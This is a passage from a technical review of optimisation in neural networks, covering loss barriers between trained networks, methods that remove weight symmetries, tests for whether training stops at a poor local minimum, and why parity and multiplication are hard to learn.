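The second design leaves all weights trainable and changes the activation function to

σ(z) = η(Fz) ⊙ z,

where z lists the inputs to a layer's units, η is the sigmoid and F is now a fixed random matrix. Each unit's output depends on the inputs to all the units. With rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) in F, the inputs (1, 2) give outputs of about (0.95, 0.54). Swapping the inputs gives (1.91, 0.73), not (0.54, 0.95), so reordering the units changes what the layer computes.

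Lim and colleagues prove that if a network has two square, invertible weight matrices and its activation function has no linear symmetry of any kind, no two weight settings compute the same function. They prove only that reordering and rescaling are not symmetries of their own activation function.

### Lower barriers and steadier descent

To measure barriers, Lim and colleagues trained at least five pairs of networks of each kind. The two networks in an asymmetric pair had the same fixed weights in the same places, but their other weights started at different random values. The table shows the barrier in test loss at the midpoint between the two trained networks. The graph network classifies research papers by subject, using the citations between them.

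| Network | Standard | Standard, aligned | Mixing activation | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8× width, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The midpoint of two standard ResNets had a higher loss than the 2.30 that results from giving all ten CIFAR-10 classes equal probability. Fixed weights lowered the barrier more than alignment did, although at ordinary width the results varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.72.

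The networks with fixed weights did not simply end up close together. In the graph experiments, the distance between them was only about 9% smaller than between standard networks. Among 20,000 pairs of small ResNets, those with fixed weights were further apart than standard ones.

Lim and colleagues also repeated Goodfellow and colleagues' test, measuring the training loss at 25 points on the line from the initial to the final weights. They trained 300 small ResNets of each kind with varied training settings. The loss never rose along the line in 26.3% of standard networks, 87.3% of those with the mixing activation (excluding 24 runs that diverged) and all 300 with fixed weights. In all 300 networks with fixed weights, the loss also stayed at or below a straight line between its first and last values, as it would for a convex function.

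### Slower training and a worse fit

In the same family of small ResNets, 10,000 standard networks averaged 74.8% accuracy on the training images, and 10,000 with fixed weights averaged 64.0%. In the graph experiments, standard networks had 84.6% accuracy in training and 71.6% on held-out papers, compared with 70.7% and 70.1% for networks with fixed weights. Lim and colleagues describe this as less overfitting. But training accuracy is more relevant to whether training gets stuck, and it was lower with fixed weights in both cases.

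Poor minima are only one possible reason. The small ResNets with fixed weights had 22% fewer trainable weights, and training also slowed as the researchers fixed more weights or made the fixed weights larger. Standard networks took 11 passes through the data on average to reach 70% training accuracy, whereas the most asymmetric ones took up to 72, so some runs may have ended too early.

The paper gives training losses in figures only for Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights. After 50 passes through the data, the losses were:

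| Bayesian network and data | Standard | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| 16-layer fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 2.29 | 1.39 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.596 | 0.600 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.803 | 0.745 |
| ResNet-20 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 1.68 | 1.62 |
| ResNet-20 with layer normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 1.97 | 1.91 |

The standard 16-layer network barely learned, but the version with fixed weights trained well. The other differences are small. Copies cause a problem for Bayesian networks because their training method fits a distribution with a single peak, while each copy of a good solution adds another peak. Ordinary training only has to find one copy, so these gains don't show that copies obstruct ordinary training. In the 16-layer network, the large fixed weights may also have helped by carrying the signal through the layers.

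### Interchangeable units without exact symmetry

Lim and colleagues warn that large fixed weights may change the loss landscape in ways unrelated to symmetry. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) tested the same design with the fixed weights set to zero, the version that provably has no permutation symmetry. On MNIST, the barriers between fully connected networks stayed high, so removing the exact symmetry was not enough to lower them. Aligning the units lowered them about as well as in standard networks. With large fixed weights, the barriers were low without alignment.

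Units can remain interchangeable on the data even if the architecture distinguishes them. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ in the earlier example always have the same value x, as neighbouring pixels nearly do. With the fixed weights at 0, the network computes v₁tanh(ax) + v₂tanh(bx). Swapping a with b and v₁ with v₂ leaves every output on such data unchanged.

Two units with large, different fixed weights can swap roles only if their trained weights become large. If the fixed weights are 5 and 1, and training adds a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the units compute tanh(5.1x) and tanh(1.2x). Swapping them would require a = −3.8 and b = 4.1, which raises a² + b² from 0.05 to 31.25. Training tends to favour small weights, so each unit is likely to take the same role in every run.

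Bürgin and colleagues derive a general estimate for the increase in the sum of squared trainable weights when units i and j trade places. If the fixed weights are much larger than the trainable ones, it is about

2‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²/μ,

where μ is the share of weights that are trainable. The vectors pᵢ and pⱼ are the parts of the two units' fixed weights that lie in the directions in which the data vary. In the example the formula gives 32, close to the actual increase of 31.2.

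If the data vary in only a few directions, a wide layer must contain units whose vectors p are close together, which makes those units nearly interchangeable. To test this, Bürgin and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units and large fixed weights on artificial data. Accuracy at the midpoint between two networks fell by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in 2 directions, 15.7 points with 8 and 6.1 points with 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks, but the trend is large. When Lim and colleagues fixed only the biases, they failed to lower the barrier, which was between 3.8 and 10.6 for ordinary-width ResNets, compared with 3.29 for standard networks. The same reasoning may explain this result, because biases can distinguish units along just one direction.

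Fixing weights at zero can work if the data contain no substitute for a missing input. In another artificial test, the data consisted of two random numbers, each copied to between one and ten of a network's 20 inputs. When each number was copied to only one input, a unit whose weight from that input was fixed at zero could not respond to the number, and the barriers between separately trained networks were low. With many copies, units could get the same information from other inputs, and the barriers were high.

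Large fixed weights may also lower barriers for a reason unrelated to asymmetry. They largely determine when a ReLU unit is on. If a unit is on for the same examples in two networks, its output on each example is a linear function of its trainable weights, so averaging the networks' weights also averages the unit's outputs. Bürgin and colleagues prove a version of this for one layer with normally distributed inputs. If each unit's trainable part is at most β times as large as its fixed part, with β below 1, the difference between the averaged layer's output and the average of the two layers' outputs is at most proportional to β^(3/2) times the size of the layer's fixed part.

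If a whole network were linear in its trainable weights, any convex loss would have no poor local minima, with or without symmetric copies of its solutions. One could separate the effects of linearity and asymmetry by giving every unit in a layer the same large fixed weights, both incoming and outgoing. The units would remain interchangeable, so if the barriers still fell, asymmetry could not be the reason.

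The same restriction can make a network worse at its task. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot approximate certain functions well if its trainable weights stay small compared with its fixed ones. This could partly explain the lower training accuracy in Lim and colleagues' experiments.

### A much smaller change to the loss

*Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024) is mainly about points between copies, where units are identical or idle. Gradient descent never separates identical units, and weight decay pulls training towards such points because giving two units the average of their weights never increases the sum of squares.

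Their method, syre, replaces the loss L(θ) with

L(θ + θ₀) + γ‖θ‖²,

where θ₀ is a fixed random vector and γ sets the strength of weight decay. If we write φ for θ + θ₀, this becomes L(φ) + γ‖φ − θ₀‖², so weight decay pulls the weights towards a random point instead of zero. The network still computes the same function when we reorder its units, but the copies no longer have the same penalty.

The toy loss with ordinary weight decay, (vw − 1)² + γ(v² + w²), has zero slope at the origin, so a run that starts there never moves. If the penalty instead pulls the weights towards v = 0.1 and w = 0.2, the slopes at the origin are −0.2γ and −0.4γ, and training moves away. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the new loss has no reflection symmetries, such as swaps of two units or sign flips, with probability 1.

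The random shifts recommended for syre are only about a hundredth the size of ordinary starting weights, so they change training far less than large fixed weights do. On CIFAR-10, small shifts did not significantly change ResNet-18's test accuracy. This suggests that symmetry was not a serious obstacle there, although shifts this small may also have left the units practically interchangeable.

Syre helped much more when units had already become identical or were likely to. Ziyin and colleagues started a ReLU network on MNIST with some of its hidden units identical. Ordinary training got stuck at a higher loss when more units started out identical, but with syre the final loss didn't depend on how many did. In another test, a network learned ten versions of MNIST one after another, each with the pixels in a different order. The ordinary network collapsed after the sixth, but the one with syre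 kept its accuracy. In a regression task where each coefficient was the product of two weights, ordinary SGD and a version of Lim and colleagues' fixed-weight method left some pairs of weights at zero, but syre did not.

Training can collapse without being trapped. When γ is at least 1 in the toy loss with ordinary weight decay, the origin is the global minimum, so training that ends there has minimised the penalised loss. Syre moves the target of the penalty, which changes both which solution is best and how easily training reaches it. Some of its gains under strong weight decay could come from the change in the best solution.

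### Removing symmetry only when measuring

Another approach removes the symmetries after training. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks, then rescaled every hidden unit so that its incoming weights had length 1, adjusting the outgoing weights to compensate. They then reordered the units of one network, layer by layer, to match another's as closely as possible. Because each unit's rescaled incoming weights lie on a sphere, they followed the shortest path between the two networks along these spheres instead of a straight line. They measured the share of training examples that a network misclassified, not the loss.

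The researchers compared networks trained with ordinary SGD, with a method that seeks flat minima, and from deliberately bad starting points that lead to sharp minima, around which the error rises quickly. All the networks had reached zero training error. After the symmetries were removed, flatter minima were closer together, with lower barriers between them. In most cases, a path with one bend connected a pair of networks with almost no errors along it. To find the bend, the researchers trained the midpoint until its error reached zero. These patterns were visible and stable only after the symmetries had been removed.

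Large fixed weights cannot explain these results, because Pittorino and colleagues did not change the architecture. But they chose networks that had already fitted the training data, so the results concern how good solutions are arranged, not how often training fails to find one. The method also ignores biases when matching units, so it removes the symmetries only approximately.

### From smoother lines to poor minima

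A loss that falls steadily from start to finish can still end at a poor minimum. The loss fell steadily for all 300 of the ResNets with fixed weights, yet networks of the same kind fitted the training images less well on average than standard ones. Low barriers between two runs don't rule out poor minima either, since both runs may have stopped at a similarly poor loss.

Fixing weights makes one family of poor minima less likely, those formed by splitting a unit in two. The two resulting units must have the same incoming weights, which is generally impossible if their fixed weights differ. They may still behave almost identically on the data. Fixed weights could also create new local minima by removing directions that would otherwise lead around a barrier, like those Rumelhart and colleagues credited to extra connections.

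A teacher-student experiment could test this more directly. If both networks had the same fixed weights in the same places, the student could reach zero loss, and the share of runs that settled at a higher loss would show how often training got stuck. But large fixed weights would give the student much of the solution in advance, so a fair comparison would need ordinary students that start equally close to the teacher.

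## When training stops at a poor loss, is a local minimum the cause?

A flat loss curve does not show that training has reached a local minimum, and researchers have rarely run the tests that could show this on large networks. For some targets, training would fail even if the loss had no poor minima.

### Telling a minimum from other causes

If the loss is smooth, a large gradient over all the training data rules out a minimum. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang et al., 2021) found that the training losses of a large image classifier and a language model levelled off while the gradient stayed far from zero. *Stuck in a What?* (Lipton, 2016) had already reported that the weights keep moving long distances through flat regions after the loss appears to have converged.

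The gradient can even grow while training goes well. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) measured the gradient over the full training data. It shrank on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT, but it barely shrank for GPT-2 and grew on ImageNet while training was still progressing. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the gradient grew with most optimisers when the learning rate fell gradually throughout the run.

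*Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) attributes this growth to the combination of weight decay, normalisation layers and a falling learning rate. Suppose a normalisation layer cancels out the size of some weights w. Doubling w then leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, so two copies of the same network can have gradients of different lengths. Gradient steps make such weights longer, and weight decay makes them shorter. If weight decay removes a fraction εγ of w at each step, the two effects balance when

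‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2γ/ε),

where g is the gradient on one batch. Cutting the learning rate ε to a hundredth therefore makes this ratio ten times larger once the balance returns.

A small gradient is weak evidence for a minimum, because saddle points, gradient-flat regions and channels to infinity have small gradients too. What counts as small is also unclear. Frye and colleagues point out that the saddle-free Newton method of Dauphin and colleagues seems to have stopped with a gradient of length about 1, only ten times smaller than during training.

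Once the gradient is close enough to zero, the eigenvalues of the Hessian can often show whether training has stopped at a local minimum. But large networks usually have many eigenvalues close to zero, which make this test inconclusive. The full Hessian of a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries, so researchers usually estimate only its most extreme eigenvalues.

Lowering the learning rate shows whether the steps are too large for the weights to settle. On the loss ½ · 25x², a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies x by −1.5 at each step, so gradient descent moves away from the minimum. At 0.05 the factor is −0.25 and x quickly settles. This matters because full-batch training usually drives the largest curvature to just above 2 divided by the learning rate, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. *Understanding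 the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) suggests that there may be no critical points near the path that are flat enough for training to settle at.

Noise from small batches has a similar effect. On the loss ½x², if the gradient noise has a standard deviation of 1, SGD hovers at an average loss of 0.026 with a learning rate of 0.1, and at 0.0025 with a rate of 0.01. If cutting the learning rate lowers the loss, the step size caused part of the earlier excess loss, but the weights may still be close to a poor minimum. If the loss doesn't drop, the lower rate may have slowed training.

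Restarting from other random weights can show that the same network can reach a lower loss, but it doesn't show what stopped the failed run. If every restart fails, good starting weights may just be rare. In the teacher-student tests with 17 units, 13% of runs succeeded, so ten restarts would all fail about a quarter of the time.

A small random disturbance should free the weights from a saddle point, but not from a strict minimum. It is hard to know how long to wait, though, because escaping a degenerate saddle like that of x² − y⁴ can take over a million steps. A larger disturbance frees the weights faster, but it can also push them out of a minimum with a narrow basin.

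Adding idle units to a network leaves its function unchanged but gives training new directions to move in. If the loss then falls, the smaller network may still have been at a minimum, as were the 17-unit students that could escape once they had an eighteenth unit. The larger network may also have a lower best loss, so the drop doesn't show that the smaller one could have done better. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity if they already know a better solution for a network of the original size.

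### Sparse networks

Pruning can provide such a solution. It trains a dense network, one with all its connections, and removes the smallest weights during training. In *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) pruned 80% to 98% of the weights of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They then trained networks that had only the surviving connections from the start. These networks ended with higher training loss and lower test accuracy than the pruned ones, whether they began from new random weights or the original starting weights.

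The training loss fell steadily along the straight line from either start to the pruned solution, but training did not follow that line. The straight line from the solution it reached to the pruned one crossed a barrier as high as the loss of an untrained network. Evci and colleagues then searched for curved paths, adjusting each curve to lower its average loss. Curves that used only the surviving connections had lower barriers, but the loss along them still did not fall steadily. When the curves could also use the missing connections, the loss fell almost steadily to the pruned solution.

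We would expect this if the sparse network had stopped at a poor minimum and the missing connections offered a way around the barrier, as Rumelhart and colleagues suggested extra connections do. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates the idea with a function of two variables, on which gradient descent can go around a hill only if both variables can change.

Another experiment by Evci and colleagues supports this explanation. They set most of a dense network's starting weights to zero, in the pattern found by pruning, but let all the weights change during training. The network reached its usual accuracy of about 76%, so the sparse start did no harm as long as the zeroed weights could change.

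Still, the evidence doesn't prove that training stopped at a minimum. The search may have missed a path within the sparse network. Evci and colleagues counted a point as stationary if the gradient was below 10⁻⁵, and reported an average of 4 × 10⁻⁶ for one setting. If this is an average per weight, the squared length of the gradient over roughly five million remaining weights is at least 8 × 10⁻⁵. Frye and colleagues required this to be below 10⁻¹⁰ in their much smaller networks. Evci and colleagues also didn't compute the Hessian or check whether ordinary training would follow the path through the dense networks.

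*DSD* (2016) prunes a trained network, trains the sparse version, then restores the removed weights and trains again. This lowered both training and validation loss on ImageNet. The final network is as large as the original, so extra capacity can't explain the gain. The paper suggests that the procedure helps the weights escape saddle points, but the additional rounds of training may also have lowered the loss.

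Permutation symmetry explains part of why sparse training is difficult. In a dense network it doesn't matter which permuted copy of a solution a run approaches, but a fixed pattern of missing connections suits only some orderings of the units. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two interchangeable weights. If one run ends with a large first weight and a second weight near zero, pruning removes the second. A run from another start may approach the copy with the two weights swapped, and the same pattern then removes the weight that should be large.

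To test this explanation, Adnan and colleagues trained two dense networks, matched their hidden units, and reordered the first network's pattern to suit the second. They then trained the second network with this pattern, starting from weights saved early in its dense training. The table shows test accuracy in percent after removing 90% of the weights:

| Pattern and starting weights | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20, 4× width, CIFAR-100 |
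|---|---|---|
| Original pattern, original network | 91.15 | 75.35 |
| Reordered pattern, new network | 89.38 | 72.48 |
| Original pattern, new network | 88.68 | 71.05 |

Reordering closed about 30% of the gap in both cases. The rest may come from imperfect matching, since the gap shrank as the networks got wider and the matches improved. The gap is in test accuracy, so we can't tell from it how much comes from training getting stuck. Still, the improvement from reordering shows that copies can matter when something outside the network's weights, here the pattern of connections, favours one ordering over another.

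### Arithmetic

Small transformers are another case where a better solution is known to exist. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads to multiply two four-digit numbers. With standard training, it got only about 1% of the products completely right, even on the training examples. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 didn't improve the result, and neither did using a network with 12 layers and eight heads.

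The same small network reached 100% accuracy when the researchers included the intermediate steps in the training examples at first, then removed them a few at a time. It reached 99% when an additional loss trained it to track the running sum behind each digit. So some setting of its weights solves the task, but standard training failed to find it.

The network learned the first two digits and the last digit of the product quickly, and one more digit later, but never the four in the middle. If we number the digits of the factors from right to left as a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃, the fourth digit of the product from the right is the last digit of

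a₀b₃ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₃b₀ + carry.

A network that has learned only some of these terms gains little, because each missing term can still change the digit to many other values.

Bai and colleagues describe the failed network as stuck in a local optimum. Their evidence is that the loss for the middle digits stayed flat although these digits still produced gradients. Such gradients don't suggest a minimum, unless they were only batch noise. Bai and colleagues also did not measure the Hessian. A long plateau would fit the results equally well.

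The difficulty also depends on the architecture. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) trained a 321-weight network that updates each position using only its neighbours, much as in long multiplication on paper. The network multiplied perfectly, even for numbers 683 times as long as those in training. But it has a different loss landscape from the transformer, so its success doesn't show what stopped the transformer.

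The same problem arises with hand-built networks for addition. On a public leaderboard kept by Papailiopoulos, the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers has 10 weights when they are set by hand and 62 when they are learned. The two networks have different designs, so the difference in size doesn't show that training gets stuck. Showing that would require training the 10-weight network itself and comparing its final loss with that of the hand-set weights.

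### Parity, where the gradient barely depends on the target

Training can also fail because the gradient contains almost no information about the function the network has to learn. The standard example is parity, where the input is d random bits and the target is 1 if a hidden subset of them contains an even number of ones, and −1 otherwise. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with 10d ReLU units on this task. A network of this size can compute every parity, but at around 30 bits, training no longer did better than guessing.

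Let p(x) be the network's output and h(x) the target. For half the squared error, the gradient is

E[p(x)∇p(x)] − E[h(x)∇p(x)],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the target, and it measures how strongly the parity h correlates with the slopes of the network's output.

No network can correlate strongly with many parities at once. There are 2^d parities, one for each subset of the d bits, and any two are uncorrelated, so they are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of functions on d bits. The squared correlations of any function with all the parities therefore add up to the average of its square. Applying this to each component of ∇p shows that if the average squared length of ∇p is at most G², the squared length of the term that depends on the target is at most G²/2^d on average over all parities.

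For d = 30, the term's length is typically at most G/32,768. An average over m random examples has an error of about G/√m, so telling one parity from another takes roughly a billion examples per step. With 100 bits, it would take about 10³⁰. With fewer examples, training follows almost the same path whatever the hidden subset is, so it can reach the right answer only by luck. The result holds for any architecture, so adding layers or units doesn't help.

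A network that always outputs zero has a very small gradient, so training from there would make no visible progress even without a local minimum. Restarts, small disturbances, smaller steps and extra units would not help either. Most of the usual tests would therefore suggest a poor minimum whether or not there was one.

The argument applies to average gradients over many examples. The gradient on a single example reveals that example's label, and a little more than d labelled examples are usually enough to find the subset by solving linear equations. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that SGD with small enough batches can learn parities efficiently if the network starts from specially designed weights, which ordinary training doesn't use.

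Labels for intermediate steps can also help. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network on sets of images, each containing a line, to predict whether the number of downward-sloping lines in a set was even or odd. Learning from the final answer alone became much slower as the number of images grew, until the network made no progress. When the researchers also provided the slope of each line as a label, the network learned quickly. The additional loss in the multiplication experiment may have helped for the same reason.

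### Hard targets without poor minima

Parity can be hard to learn even where theorems rule out most poor minima. Furman and colleagues prove this for tree tensor networks in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. In these networks, each node of a tree takes a list of numbers from every branch below it, multiplies entries from different lists, and passes weighted sums of the products upwards. Only the weights are trained. If every node has only one branch below it, the tree is a network without activation functions, so the toy loss (vw − 1)² is the simplest case.

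These networks can compute logical formulas. If the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the bits 0 and 1, suitable weights make a node compute AND, OR or XOR, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A tree of XOR nodes computes parity. Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that an algorithm that receives only limited-precision averages over the data cannot learn all parities efficiently, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of bits. Gradient descent on the full data is such an algorithm, so it cannot efficiently learn some targets that a small tree can compute.

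Yet the loss has no poor local minima under these conditions:

- The connections form a tree, with no loops.
- The loss is the squared error, averaged over all possible inputs.
- The target is realisable, meaning that some setting of the weights computes it exactly.
- The minimum is a minimum-norm point, meaning that no other weights computing the same function have a smaller sum of squares.

The last condition requires the weights to have the smallest sum of squares among all weights that compute the same function. In the toy loss, v = w = 1 is such a minimum-norm point, with a sum of 2, but v = 2 and w = ½ is not, because its sum is 4.25. Gradient flow that starts at a minimum-norm point stays at such points, and weight decay quickly moves other weights towards them.

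Poor local minima can exist among the remaining points, but none is strict. From every parameter setting that doesn't compute the target, some path leads to lower loss without the loss ever increasing along the way. Furman and colleagues also show that dropping their conditions can allow poor minima, so the theorem doesn't carry over to ordinary networks, many of which have such minima.

Every critical point that is not a global minimum is a saddle point, and occurs where a smaller tree could compute the same function, much as identical units in an ordinary network could be replaced by one. For parity on n bits, where n is a power of two and at least 4, Furman and colleagues examine the point where every weight is ½. At that point, the network assigns ½ to both possible answers for every input.

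To do better, the network must correlate with the parity of all n bits. Each of the n/2 lowest nodes receives two bits, and while all its weights are equal, its output doesn't depend on them. So every one of these nodes has to change, and so does the top node, which otherwise treats both answers alike. The correlation is therefore a sum of products that each contain at least n/2 + 1 small changes. Within a small distance r of the saddle point, the loss can fall by at most

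C r^(n/2 + 1),

where C is a constant that may depend on n. Furman and colleagues call this a saddle of order at least n/2. An ordinary strict saddle has order 1. With 30 inputs the exponent would be 16, so halving the distance would make the greatest possible gain 65,536 times smaller. (The theorem covers 32 inputs, for which the exponent is 17.)

The saddle could explain why gradient descent fails on parity, but this has not been proved. Kearns's theorem relies on the number of different parities, not on the shape of the loss. The saddle result concerns a single point, which training might never come near. Together they show that a failed run is not evidence of a poor minimum, even when the network can compute the target exactly.

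### Language models that fail from some random seeds

Repeating a language model's training is expensive, so most developers train each model only once. In *Through the Looking Glass*, a study of how transformers produce their predictions, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture eight times. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

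Five runs ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7 on held-out text, and three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word fragment, so the failed runs had losses between 0.13 and 0.73 above the best. The failed models are unlikely to have memorised their training text, because each run went through its data only once. The five good runs show that the network could reach a lower loss. With only eight runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 76%.

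Oskin found that activity in the early layers used roughly 98 to 107 independent directions in the good models but only 30 to 46 in the failed ones. This loss of variety may be a symptom of the failure or part of its cause. Oskin lists the failed runs because collapsed models can look easier to interpret than good ones. The comparison of the seeds includes no gradients or Hessian eigenvalues, so it doesn't show whether training stopped at a minimum, slowed down on a plateau, or became unstable.

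A larger set of runs suggests that such failures are uncommon, at least in well-tested setups. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 runs of the Pythia language models, ten for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Only two runs, both at the largest size, were outliers with unusually low scores on standard tests. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

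van der Wal and colleagues traced the change in these two runs with statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread. They used a statistical model to sort the saved versions of each network into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, whereas the two outliers entered one state too early and later fell back to earlier ones. The weights had begun to differ long before test scores dropped. During the drop, the spread of the weight matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, collapsed after an earlier rise.

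These measurements show how the runs went wrong but don't identify the cause. A loss spike fits better with steps that had become too large for the local curvature than with training settling at a minimum, although the weights may have reached a poor region afterwards. Since van der Wal and colleagues published 154 saved versions of every run, others could resume the two outliers from just before the spikes with a lower learning rate. If the spikes disappeared and the runs caught up with the rest, step size would be a more likely cause than a poor minimum.

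## If two minima have equal loss, does it matter which one training reaches?

Two networks can fit the training data equally well but behave very differently on new inputs. Training from random starts usually reaches solutions that do about equally well on new examples similar to the training data. These solutions differ more on unusual inputs, and how they differ can depend on small chance events early in training.

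### When training commits to a minimum

On Lee and colleagues' function ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², gradient descent from y = 0.001 ends at the minimum at y = 1, but from y = −0.001 it ends at the one at y = −1. Once y has reached 0.5, only a shift in y of more than 0.5 can change the outcome. The two minima are mirror images, so even when a tiny difference in the starting point determines which one training reaches, the outcome doesn't necessarily matter.

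Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for the point at which image classifiers commit to a basin. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders and different random distortions of the images. If the classification error along the straight line between the finished networks rose less than 2 percentage points above the average of their own errors, they counted the two as sharing a basin. The table shows how much of the training the copies had to share:

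| Network and data | Shared training needed |
|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | none |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% |

When the copies separated at the very start, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet. These figures are for test images; on the training images, ResNet-50 needed more shared training, and Inception-v3 did not meet the criterion at any point tested. Giving ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies a full-length training run after the split made no difference, so the result isn't explained by late-separating copies having less time to drift apart.

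Sparse networks that settled on a basin late in training tended to be less accurate. Frankle and colleagues pruned trained networks and retrained the remaining weights from their original starting values. The sparsest networks matched the full network's accuracy only if their copies ended in the same basin. Copies of a ResNet-20 with 17% of its weights ended in different basins, and its accuracy was 3.2 percentage points below the full network's. When retraining started from weights saved early in training instead, the copies ended in the same basin and the sparse networks reached full accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether ending in different basins lowers accuracy or whether something else causes both.

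Different data orders keep disturbing the copies until the end of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead disturbed one copy once, then trained both on identical batches. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start produced a large loss barrier between the finished networks. The same small disturbances produced much lower barriers when applied after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, a disturbance had to be about 10% of the size of the initial weights to produce any barrier. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and using a wider, shallower network each reduced this sensitivity, but even together they did not eliminate it.

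Frankle and colleagues did not align the units before measuring barriers. The copies start with their units in the same order, but units could still exchange roles during training, and the barrier would then separate two orderings of the same solution. Kwok and colleagues tested this by reordering the units with weight matching, which did not lower the barriers at all. Weight matching can miss a good reordering, but it has recovered the correct order when one network was an exact reordered copy of another, so these networks are probably not reordered copies. The networks also made better ensembles when their internal activity differed more, whereas averaging the outputs of two reordered copies would give the same predictions as either one alone.

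Training can also settle a language model into one region of weight space early. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights for 9,536 steps. In one run, they replaced one of the 256 passages in the batch at step 200, then continued with the same data as in an undisturbed run. The two finished models were 44% as far apart as models trained from different seeds, but the loss barrier between them was only 0.15, compared with 4.93 for models from different seeds.

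Speck and Shepard conclude that the new passage moved the model within its basin. That holds only if a barrier of 0.15 is low enough to ignore, and 0.15 is about four times the spread in final loss among Oskin's five successful runs of a similar model. The barrier of 4.93 between models from different seeds is also hard to interpret, because they did not align those models. The models' internal activity was very similar by a measure that ignores rotations, but showed almost no similarity when compared unit by unit. Much of the barrier may therefore arise because the models are rotated versions of similar solutions.

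### Why noise keeps training in place

Curved paths of low loss connect many separately trained networks, yet SGD doesn't seem to wander along them from one solution to another. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain this by changes in curvature. Their simplest model has two variables and the loss

V(x, y) = ½g(y)x²,

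where g(y) is always positive. The line x = 0 is the floor of a valley, and the loss there is zero for every y. The function g determines how steeply the walls rise, so the valley is narrow where g is large. On the floor itself, nothing favours one value of y over another.

Noise keeps pushing the weights off the floor. On the walls the loss does depend on y, and it is lower where the valley is wider. Without noise, x would change at the rate −g(y)x and y at the rate −½g′(y)x². Now add random pushes of strength T to both. If x moves much faster than y, then x settles into a normal distribution around zero with variance T/g(y) before y has changed much. We can therefore replace x² by T/g(y), which gives an average push on y of

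−½g′(y) · T/g(y) = −d/dy [(T/2) ln g(y)].

So y moves as if it were on a surface of height (T/2) ln g(y), although the real floor is flat. Di Carlo and colleagues give the height as T ln g(y) because they lose a factor of ½ when they differentiate V. Their error doubles the strength of the push on y but doesn't change its direction. Physicists call this push entropic because it comes from random motion and disappears when T is zero.

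In the long run, the probability of finding the weights near a given y is proportional to 1/√g(y). A stretch of the valley with four times the curvature is therefore half as likely as an equally long stretch elsewhere. This effect is small, but it multiplies across a network's many steep directions. If the curvature is four times as high in 20 of them, the stretch is 2⁻²⁰ times as likely, or about one millionth.

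If the floor is flat, the noise strength cancels out of these probabilities, so more noise makes the weights drift faster without changing where they spend most of their time. If the loss varies along the floor, the slope also pushes the weights toward lower loss. Stronger noise then gives curvature more influence relative to the slope, and the weights can move toward higher loss.

The toy loss (vw − 1)² has such a valley along the curve vw = 1. The curvature across it is 2(v² + w²), which is 4 at v = w = 1 and 8.5 at v = 2, w = ½. Noise of this kind therefore pushes the weights towards v = w = 1. This doesn't change what the network does, because every point on the curve gives the same function. Confinement matters only if the function is different at the other end of the path.

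Di Carlo and colleagues looked for the effect in Wide ResNets, a type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They connected separately trained networks by low-loss paths and measured the curvature along these paths. The loss was often lower along the path than at its ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from both ends. They then placed networks at points on a path and trained them with SGD, moving the weights back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps.

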